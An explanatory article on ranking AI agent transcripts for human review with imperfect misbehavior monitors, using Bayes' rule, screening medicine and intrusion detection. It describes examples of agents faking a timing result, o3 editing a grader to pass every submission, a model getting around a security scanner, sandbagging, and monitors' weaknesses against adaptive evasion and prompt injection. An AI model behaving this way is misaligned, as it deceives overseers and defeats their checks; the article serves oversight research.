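# Using Uncalibrated Misbehavior Monitors to Rank AI Transcripts for Human Review When Misbehavior Is Rare

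## What does it mean to use a misbehavior monitor as a ranking?

AI developers run many of their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code, calling software tools and acting on the results. Each run leaves a transcript, which records the instructions, the model's reasoning where it is available, its actions and the tool results. A few transcripts contain misbehavior, such as faking a test result, switching off a check on the agent's own work or, most worrying to developers, sabotaging research into AI risks. People can read only a tiny share of the transcripts, so developers run a monitor over them, an automated system that reads a transcript, or the model's internal activations, and gives a suspicion score.

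Triage ranking means using a monitor's scores only to decide the order in which people review transcripts. A developer may be able to use the scores this way even though serious misbehavior is very rare and a score of 9 out of 10 does not usually mean a 90% chance of misbehavior.

### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor to build is a second language model told to look for misbehavior. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, built such monitors to accompany *MALT* (2025), its dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts. The researchers split each transcript into chunks, repeated its first five messages in every chunk so that each included the task, and asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The monitors look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a task in an unintended way, and sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. They can miss obvious cases. One agent,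 asked to speed up a piece of code, replaced the function that reports the time so that its code appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor gave this transcript a 0, citing the agent's legitimate optimizations.

A probe works on different material. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that developers train on those numbers to separate labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the basic version. For a text of *n* tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, and a learned list of weights w, the score is

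(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n.

The monitored model already computes the activations, so running the probe adds almost no cost. The best probes in the study made about as few errors as language-model classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But because the formula takes an average, a short harmful passage in a very long text barely changes the result, so Kramár and colleagues also tried probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) notes that other researchers train probes to detect deception or prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

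How well a monitor ranks transcripts depends heavily on the information it receives. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists the possible inputs as an agent's actions, outputs, activations and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that receive only actions. METR found that the gain varies with the type of misbehavior. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which tends to show in the code itself, but it hurt the detection of sandbagging, which can look like an honest failure. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls the chain of thought a fragile source of evidence and warns that technical and commercial pressures could make it unavailable.

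Monitors also differ in when they run. The Google DeepMind probes examine a user's request, so the system can step in before the model answers. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, checks reasoning and actions while the agent works. It can stop a conversation, but it can't undo an action that has already finished. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring as the way AI companies watch the agents they use internally. A monitor flags suspicious transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers judge the flagged ones and choose a response. Ranking mostly suits offline review, because it requires a batch of transcripts to compare and time for a person to read them.

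### Three uses of one score

A hypothetical developer's models produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week. Twenty of them contain serious misbehavior, though nobody at the company knows that number. The base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain the misbehavior sought, is 1 in 50,000. The review capacity, the number of transcripts that people can examine properly in a week, is 200. A monitor gives every transcript a score between 0 and 1.

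The developer could use the score as an alarm by setting a cut-off above which the system acts automatically, such as by refusing a request or halting an agent. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use their probes this way. The scores of other transcripts don't affect whether a given transcript triggers the alarm. The developer needs to know how often the alarm goes off wrongly and how often it fails to go off when it should. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms the most weight when they chose their cut-off, because false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

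The developer could instead treat the scores as probabilities and use them to estimate how many transcripts contain misbehavior. If the scores were true probabilities, their sum over the week would be the expected number of misbehaving transcripts, about 20. But if the monitor never gives a transcript less than 0.01, the sum is at least 10,000, five hundred times too high, even if the monitor ranks all 20 bad transcripts at the very top. Errors of this kind are a concern whenever a monitor is used to estimate a rate. The research lab Transluce, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Among the sessions that came from a public dataset, it found severe evasion of oversight in 1.9% and severely misleading claims of success in 1.8%. The judge gave yes-or-no verdicts. While designing the judge's instructions, Transluce had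 a second model argue against each severe verdict, since every false positive would have inflated the rate.

The third use is ranking. The developer sorts the million transcripts by score, and reviewers read from the top until they have filled the 200 slots. This requires less of a monitor than an estimate does, because only the order of the scores matters. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04, which lowers their sum from 1.7 to 1.21 but leaves the reading list the same.

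Even when used only as a ranking, a monitor has to perform well. If reviewers picked their 200 transcripts at random, they would find a misbehaving one about once every five years. With a perfect ranking, all 20 misbehaving transcripts would come first, and the other 180 they read would be harmless. Real monitors fall somewhere in between, and their value depends on how many harmless transcripts outscore each of the 20. If 200 or more outscore a misbehaving transcript, reviewers never reach it. Ties also make a ranking less useful. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10. If a monitor gives 3,000 transcripts the top score, reviewers can't use the score to decide which of them to read first.

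### Screening programs

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The standard text is Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a monograph for the World Health Organization. They adopt a 1951 American definition of screening as the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease by tests that staff can apply rapidly. The tests sort apparently well people into those who probably have a disease and those who probably do not. The definition adds that "a screening test is not intended to be diagnostic" and that people with suspicious results go on to a physician for diagnosis. Part of the purpose is economic, since a quick test saves the time of highly trained staff.

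The same procedure can be used for screening or diagnosis. The AFMC textbook chapter *Chapter 9 Screening* distinguishes the two by a person's risk before the test. Screening is for people without symptoms who are at average risk, while diagnosis is for people with signs of higher risk. Similarly, a high monitor score shows only that a transcript belongs in a higher-risk group that deserves a closer look.

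Wilson and Jungner give ten principles for deciding whether to screen for a disease. The disease should be an important problem, with an early stage that doctors can recognize and a course they understand. There should be a suitable test that people will accept, an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and the search should continue over time. A rare disease can still be worth screening for. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that is extremely uncommon but has very serious consequences if doctors do not find and treat it very early in life. Similarly, searching for 20 transcripts in a million can be worthwhile if the consequences of missing them are serious enough.

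*Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traces many of these ideas to American writers from the preceding fifteen years. One list from 1957 included the warning that false positives burden diagnostic facilities and discredit screening itself. Later writers paid more attention to how screening programs are run. *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) collected 41 sets of principles and condensed them into 12. Six of the 12 concern the program as a whole, including its staff, facilities and coordination, and others call for agreed cut-offs and an agreed course of action after a positive result. By that standard, even a monitor with excellent scores is not yet a screening program if nobody is free to follow them up.

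The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Medical screening | Monitoring of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Apparently healthy population | A week's transcripts, nearly all harmless |
| Prevalence of the disease | Base rate of the misbehavior |
| Quick, cheap test | Monitor's score |
| Test level at which a person goes on to a physician | Cut-off: a score, or the 200th place in the ranking |
| Diagnostic examination | Careful reading by a person |
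| Places at the clinic | Review capacity |
| Treatment | Repairing damage, restricting or retraining the model |

### The basic measures

The measures for judging a monitor also come from medical screening. Wilson and Jungner illustrate them with 100 people, of whom 20 have anemia. The test measures hemoglobin in the blood, and a low level counts as positive. The tester can set the cutoff at 12 grams per 100 milliliters or at a stricter 10.

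| Cut-off | Anemic, flagged | Healthy, flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 g | 19 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 95% | 12.5% | 19 of 29, or 66% |
| 10 g | 15 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 75% | 2.5% | 15 of 17, or 88% |

A monitor's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of misbehaving transcripts that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. (Medical writers often report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain misbehavior. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common misbehavior is, because each is measured within one group. Precision depends on the relative size of the two groups and falls steeply when misbehavior is rare.

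As the table shows, moving the cut-off to reduce missed cases increases false alarms, and vice versa. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the results for every possible cut-off, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. Each of the table's two rows is a point on such a curve. The curve for a worthless test is the diagonal, because the test flags sick and healthy people at equal rates.

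The area under this curve, called AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three misbehaving transcripts score 9, 7 and 3, and four harmless ones score 8, 2, 1 and 0. The 9 is higher than all four harmless scores, and the 7 and the 3 are each higher than three of them, so the misbehaving transcript scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. METR reports 0.96 for its best monitor of reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average above 0.91 for probes that look for conversations where an error could seriously harm the user, and recommends them as a first filter that takes little compute.

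These are good figures, but they summarize the whole ROC curve, and the developer with 200 review slots can use only the part with the lowest false-positive rates. METR's researchers judged that they could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% in their own evaluations, and at that rate their best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Across a million transcripts, the same rate would produce about 50,000 false positives. To stay within 200 slots, the developer needs a rate below 0.02%, where monitors with the same AUC of 0.96 can catch very different shares of the misbehavior.

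Calibration is separate from ranking ability. Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so about 40 of 50 transcripts with a score of 0.8 should contain misbehavior. If only five do, the score overstates the risk eightfold. A monitor can be very badly calibrated and still rank perfectly, for instance by giving 0.99 to every transcript with misbehavior and 0.98 to every harmless one. A monitor that gave each of the million transcripts a score of 0.00002 would be calibrated, since 20 of them contain misbehavior, but it would be useless for deciding which to read.

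### Where the analogy is weak

All of these measures except the order of the scores require knowing which cases are real. Wilson and Jungner state that their table of true and false results assumes a definitive examination of the whole population. For AI misbehavior, there is often no such examination. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judge could label a transcript a "tough call" if repeated judgments would split about evenly. In one such transcript, an agent listed a new menu link under "verified working" although it could not see the page. The agent had written the link itself and the new version of the site had gone live, so it was unclear whether this was a false claim or a fair inference. Transluce's researchers also lacked the full codebase, so they could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. In addition, some users seemed to consent tacitly when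 an agent bypassed review.

Medicine has a version of this difficulty. Wilson and Jungner contrast conditions that split a population into two humps, as they expect phenylketonuria to do, with measurements such as blood pressure that vary smoothly across everyone. Further tests can establish whether a borderline patient has the first kind of condition, but for the second, somebody has to decide where disease begins. Overstated success looks more like blood pressure. Deliberate sabotage may be closer to phenylketonuria, since there is a fact about what the model was doing, but the transcript may not contain evidence of it. METR expects some sandbagging to leave nothing for a reader to find. A physician can order another test, but a reviewer may have only the transcript that the monitor has already scored, so the same thing can fool both. Reviewers can judge better when they can also check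 system records or ask the person who set the task.

Timing also weakens the comparison with medical screening. Screening helps patients when doctors find a disease early enough to change its course. Offline review finds actions an agent has already taken, so it often helps by limiting the damage and preventing a repeat.

The most serious difference is that an AI system, or a person misusing one, may adapt to get past a monitor, whereas a tumor does not change its appearance to get past a scan. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that took steps to get around a security scanner and wrote openly that it was doing so. The company concluded that models working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. A hemoglobin test that caught 95% of cases last year will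 probably catch about the same share this year. We can't assume the same of a monitor, because the transcripts that matter most may come from models that have learned what it misses.

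## Why are most flags false alarms when misbehavior is rare?

Even a monitor that no model tries to evade will flag mostly harmless transcripts if misbehavior is rare enough. Suppose the developer with 1,000,000 transcripts a week, 20 of which contain serious misbehavior, uses a monitor that flags 90% of transcripts with misbehavior and 1% of harmless ones. The monitor flags 18 of the 20, along with about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless transcripts. Reviewers therefore face about 10,018 flagged transcripts, of which 18 contain misbehavior, a precision of 0.18%.

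There are about 50,000 harmless transcripts for every misbehaving one, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 500 false alarms for each real case.

### The precision formula

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the precision of any monitor at any base rate. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Of all transcripts, a share πs are misbehaving and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless and flagged. So

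precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

In the example, this is 0.00002 × 0.9 / (0.00002 × 0.9 + 0.99998 × 0.01), or about 0.0018.

Odds make it easier to see what would raise this number. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of one fifth corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In this form,

odds that a flagged transcript contains misbehavior = π/(1 − π) × s/f.

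The prior odds, π/(1 − π), are the odds that a transcript contains misbehavior before anyone looks at the monitor's output. The likelihood ratio, s/f, is how many times more probable a flag is for a misbehaving transcript than for a harmless one. Here the prior odds are 1 to 49,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so a flag raises the odds of misbehavior to 90 to 49,999, or about 1 to 556.

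For half of the flags to be correct, the odds after a flag would have to be 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 50,000. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of 0.0018%, or 18 false alarms in the week. Catching all 20 cases would raise the likelihood ratio only from 90 to 100, and precision from 0.18% to 0.20%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would roughly double precision.

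The flag is still informative. If reviewers filled their 200 weekly slots with transcripts drawn at random from the flagged ones, they would find a misbehaving transcript about every three weeks, compared with once in five years if they drew from all transcripts. Whether a precision of 0.18% justifies the reviewers' time depends on how serious a missed case would be, which matters when choosing the cut-off.

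### The same problem in computer security

Security researchers met this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. An intrusion detection system reads a network's logs and raises an alarm when the activity looks like an attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to these systems. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when interpreting evidence for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

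Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes 20 records in a million, the same base rate as in the running example. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of them, precision is still 58%.

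Even if one person can check every alarm, most alarms will be false when real intrusions are rare. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and supposed that the site's one security officer could handle 100 false alarms a day, which allows a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With at most two real intrusions, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about them. There were no experiments on security staff to support this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. This standard may be too strict for triage ranking, since a reviewer who works through a list expects most of it to be harmless, while an alarm interrupts other work.

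Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognize attacks, and that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. By that measure, the monitor in the running example produces 500 false alarms for each misbehaving transcript that exists, which is a more useful description than a 1% false alarm rate.

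Axelsson also compared this requirement with published tests. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. Systems that flag unusual activity did worst. Systems that look for signatures of known attacks sometimes came close to meeting the requirement, but in the largest evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. That is discouraging for AI developers, who also want to catch misbehavior that nobody has described yet. Axelsson did not think the requirement was impossible to meet, and wrote that proving it impossible would take as much further work as proving it possible.

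The paper leaves open how much data should count as one case, and the same question arises in AI monitoring. A monitor may score a long transcript in chunks and flag the whole transcript if any chunk scores high. If a harmless transcript has 50 chunks, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A developer who tests single chunks and expects the same 0.1% rate for whole transcripts could get about 50 times as many flagged harmless transcripts as expected.

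### Why benchmark results look so much better

Researchers often test monitors on datasets in which half the examples are bad, partly because a realistic dataset would need a very large number of harmless examples for each bad one. Precision depends on the base rate, so its value on such a dataset does not carry over to real traffic. F1, a common score that combines precision p and sensitivity s as 2ps/(p + s), does not carry over either. Here is the monitor from the running example at three base rates.

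| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.18% | 0.004 |

Some test sets are even less realistic. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a method that detects failed agent runs, on a test set where 144 of the 165 runs had failed. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 0.87. The paper notes that no real deployment has such a failure rate, and that at realistic rates most flags would be false alarms.

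AUC does not depend on the base rate, but a high AUC does not guarantee that reviewers will find misbehavior, because AUC gives every part of the ranking equal weight and reviewers see only the top. Suppose a monitor ranks 40,000 harmless transcripts above all 20 misbehaving ones and the other 960,000 or so below them. Each misbehaving transcript outscores 96% of the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.96, yet reviewers who read the top 200 transcripts find no misbehavior. Suppose a second monitor puts 19 of the 20 at the very top but scores the last one below 80% of the harmless transcripts. Its AUC is also 0.96, because (19 × 1 + 0.2)/20 = 0.96, but reviewers find 19 cases in the first 19 transcripts they read.

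Real detectors can have this weakness too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that look for agents controlled by an attacker. One had an AUC of 0.879. When its cut-off was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs contained an attack, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every correct flag. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would fall to 0.4%. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 4, so if 1 in 50,000 runs contained an attack, roughly one flag in 12,000 would be correct. Another detector ranked runs better, with an AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at the 2% base rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks at a cut-off meant to catch 80%.

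The same paper shows that even the false-positive rate carries over to new data less well than the formula suggests, because it depends on which harmless cases the test includes. At a 2% base rate, the detector with the AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary. Precision fell to 7.6% when 27% of them were hard cases, which detectors more easily mistake for attacks, and to 3.9% when all of them were hard. An AI developer's own traffic may be full of hard cases. For example, staff who build tests for deception will produce many harmless transcripts in which a model discusses how to deceive someone. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary coding tasks would be a poor guide to how often a monitor flags those transcripts.

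### PreAct-Bench at lower base rates

Unlike most benchmarks, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports what its results would mean at a more realistic base rate. It contains 1,000 descriptions of step-by-step actions in five areas, such as academia and cybersecurity, arranged in pairs with one ethical sequence and one that leads to an unethical act. In one scenario, an agent prepares to favor chosen candidates for doctoral admission by revising the rubric and discussing how applicants fit with the faculty. The benchmark cuts off each unethical sequence before the first openly unethical step, and the monitor has to predict how it ends.

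The researchers assumed that 8% of cases are unethical. In every 100 cases, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would then flag about 7 of the 8 unethical ones and about 9 of the other 92, so only 44% of its flags would be correct (its precision). The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%, thresholds they describe as lenient. No model they tested met both.

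The table gives five of the models. The likelihood ratios and the last column follow from the reported figures and the odds formula.

| Model | Average F1, balanced data | Unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% | Implied likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 6 | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% | No false alarms to measure | Unknown |
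| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% | 95 | 0.19% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 9 | 0.018% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% | 99 | 0.20% |

Balanced F1 would be a bad way to choose among these monitors. Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table but the lowest precision, while gpt-oss-120B has the lowest F1 but one of the highest precisions. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, a much smaller model, also has a higher F1 than gpt-oss-120B, though it may have learned nothing. It scored exactly 0.667 in all five areas, which is what a monitor that flags everything scores on balanced data, with a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1.

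The 8% comes from the share of user requests to chatbots that are malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It is probably far too high for serious misbehavior. At 8%, a monitor needs a likelihood ratio of about 27 to reach 70% precision. Three of the five models in the table achieve this, but those three miss too many cases. At 1 in 50,000, the same precision would require a likelihood ratio of about 117,000, and the ratio of every model with a measurable false-positive rate is more than a thousand times too low.

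A benchmark of ordinary size can rule out bad monitors, but it is too small to show that a monitor is precise enough for very rare misbehavior. GPT-5.4's precision was 100%, for example, but the benchmark has only about 500 ethical cases. If the model's true false-positive rate were 0.6%, it would get through 500 ethical cases without a false alarm about 5% of the time. At that rate it would raise about 6,000 false alarms in the developer's week and catch about 14 real cases, a precision of 0.23%. To show with similar confidence that half of its flags would be correct, the researchers would need a run of more than 200,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

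Some misbehavior is more common. Transluce's judge found severe evasion of oversight in 1.9% of public coding sessions. At that rate, about 65% of the flags from a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 95 would be correct. A developer could therefore use the same monitor as a fairly reliable alarm for common kinds of corner-cutting, even though nearly all its flags for sabotage would be wrong.

### MALT and the study by Hall and Thompson

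The most direct evidence on false alarms in agent transcripts comes from METR's MALT dataset and a later study that used it. METR's staff and contractors checked 2,690 of the transcripts by hand and found the behavior they were looking for in 1,676 (62%). METR warns that this share doesn't estimate the base rate, because its researchers searched for bad cases, using suspiciously high task scores and keywords such as "cheating" and "hack". For the same reason, it makes sense for METR to report sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate instead of precision.

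The examples of misbehavior also vary in quality. MALT has 103 natural examples of reward hacking but none of severe sandbagging. To get examples of sandbagging, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its tasks, then had another model edit mentions of the instruction out of Claude's reasoning. METR says that many of these prompted examples are obvious and that models might hide their intentions better in practice. Its sensitivity figures may therefore be too high for well-hidden misbehavior, which matters most.

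MALT has too few checked harmless transcripts to measure a very low false-positive rate. METR checked 1,014, so a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 51 false alarms. At the 0.02% rate that would fit the developer's review capacity, there would usually be none. MALT has another 8,229 transcripts that are presumed harmless, but METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If a researcher used these transcripts to measure a very low false-positive rate, up to about 490 correct flags could be counted as false alarms.

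In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests a year later with an emphasis on scale. They started from METR's investigation of a swarm of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team had to use AI models for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and warned that those models were often unreliable.

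Hall and Thompson gave METR's original monitoring prompt to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, and to three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky behavior by agents working for real users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

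At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Some cases were easy to catch. In one that every monitor flagged, OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system that solves programming problems and noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it. It edited the scoring function to pass every submission and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept the result. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98%. METR reported 87% for its best monitor and cautions that estimates from so few natural cases are noisy.

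Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they got. OpenTools gives the ratio as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. By the odds formula, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would reach that precision only if roughly 3% or 4% of transcripts contained misbehavior. Misbehavior is much rarer in the running example, so a monitor with 98% sensitivity and the same false-positive rate would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each case it caught.

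Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behavior, but are extremely useful for assessing how common it is on average. Catching nearly every instance is even less feasible at lower base rates, and the models are useful for assessing how common bad behavior is only if the error in the estimate is small enough relative to the number of bad transcripts. To estimate that number, a developer has to subtract the expected false alarms from the flags, so any error in the false-positive rate carries over to the estimate. With 1,014 harmless transcripts, the sampling error on a rate of 5% is about 0.7 percentage points, which would shift the estimate by about 7,000 transcripts in a million. The estimate would be rough but usable if 30,000 of the million were bad, and worthless if only 20 were.

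The developer's reviewers could read only 0.4% of the flagged transcripts, so what they find depends on how the monitor's scores order those transcripts. A catch rate at a 5% false-positive rate does not measure that order.

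## Are monitors' scores calibrated, and can they be made so?

A monitor's scores can be wrong as probabilities. For example, only 1% of the transcripts it scores at 0.9 might contain misbehavior. The scores can also rank harmless transcripts above ones that contain misbehavior. A developer can often correct the probabilities by applying a formula to the scores, but correcting the ranking usually requires a different monitor.

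Suppose a batch has five transcripts, of which A and B contain misbehavior. The table shows the scores from two monitors, one for each fault.

| Transcript | Misbehavior | Inflated scores | Scrambled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| C | No | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| D | No | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| E | No | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The inflated scores add up to 4.74, far more than the two real cases, but a reviewer with time for two transcripts would read A and B and find both cases. The scrambled scores add up to exactly 2, but the same reviewer would read C and B and find only one case, because A is ranked last.

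*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a formula that keeps a monitor's scores in the same order can't change its AUC, so no such formula could put the scrambled scores in the right order.

### How current monitors perform

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, arranged in pairs with a misbehaving and a harmless response to the same task. Each misbehaving response breaks safety rules or permissions, shows sycophancy or bias (a cue in the prompt sways the answer), or engages in specification gaming (the model exploits a loophole in the task). To exclude ordinary mistakes, the researchers kept only sycophancy cases where the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.

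The share of misbehavior that the monitors missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), as we would expect if they ordered the samples about equally well but used different cut-offs. However, many monitors did worse than one of the best monitors on both measures. Different cut-offs can't explain that, so they must also order the samples less well.

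The monitors' errors also varied with the type of misbehavior. Most monitors missed a lot of sycophancy and bias but rarely raised false alarms about either. When required to quote evidence, monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms.

These monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the benchmark doesn't measure calibration. Such verdicts are also a poor basis for ranking because all the flagged transcripts tie.

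*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, Oxford, 2026) used scores from 1 to 10 and tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models with different prompts. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two ways of misusing an agent. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the agent follows hostile instructions in a tool result, such as an email.

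Researchers prompted a monitor, Google's Gemma 4, to read the whole conversation and rate how malicious its tasks were. Its AUC was 0.96 for decomposition attacks but 0.52 for prompt injection, barely better than guessing. Every injection transcript contained hostile instructions, even when the agent ignored them, so the monitor gave high scores to harmless and harmful transcripts alike. When the researchers asked the same model to rate only the agent's latest action, the AUC for prompt injection rose to 0.985. Recalibrating the original scores could not have achieved this, because it would not have corrected their order.

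Rating actions did not fix every ranking problem. In another test, the agent received requests that built toward a harmful goal and refused at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. In a real ranking, reviewers would spend time on such refusals that they could have spent on misbehavior.

For decomposition attacks, even the best Gemma monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Most of the other first flags came too early. This timing matters less for offline review.

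These results may not carry over to real agents, because a single Gemma model completed all the transcripts and invented the tool results in them. The benchmark also covers attacks by users and outsiders, which may be easier to recognize than sabotage by the agent itself.

### When too many transcripts get the top score

Some of the Oxford monitors had a high AUC but no usable cut-off. A developer can usually make a monitor flag fewer transcripts by raising its cut-off, but only as far as the highest score it gives. If 15% of harmless transcripts have that score, any cut-off that flags anything will flag at least 15% of harmless transcripts. Pramod and colleagues call this share the saturation floor. They allowed a false-positive rate of up to 10%, so a monitor with a higher floor has no usable cut-off.

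One monitor had a floor of 15% and an AUC of 0.907. The two figures are compatible because a tie counts as half a win in the AUC. If every misbehaving transcript got the top score, each would outscore 85% of the harmless transcripts and tie with the other 15%, giving an AUC of 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925.

The researchers chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most monitors had a usable cut-off. They also looked at a 2% limit for three main prompts on both kinds of attack, with Gemma as the monitor, and found no usable cut-off in five of the six cases.

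The developer with 200 weekly review slots can accept a false positive rate of only about 0.02%. If 15% of harmless transcripts tied for the top score, the tie would include about 150,000 of them each week. Even if all 20 of the week's misbehaving transcripts were also in the tie, reviewers who picked 200 transcripts from it at random would find a misbehaving one only about every 37 weeks.

Coarse scores cause a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in the Oxford study, gave only whole-number scores. When it rated the decomposition attacks by reading the whole conversation, a cut-off of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless transcripts. A cut-off of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of the attacks, and there was no option in between. The researchers got a finer scale for models they ran themselves by averaging five scores.

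Reasoning before giving a verdict can push a monitor's scores to the extremes. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple tested a small language model trained to recognize unsafe text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of unsafe text when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy. As a model reasoned about one harmless message, the probability it assigned to the message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When many errors have near-certain scores, no cut-off can separate them from correct verdicts.

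*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of a reasoning model's scores were zero or one. With a false-positive limit of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Chegini and colleagues got much better results from the probability that a model assigned to the word "unsafe" than from its stated confidence. At a 1% false-positive rate, stated confidence detected no unsafe examples on several datasets. Combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of both.

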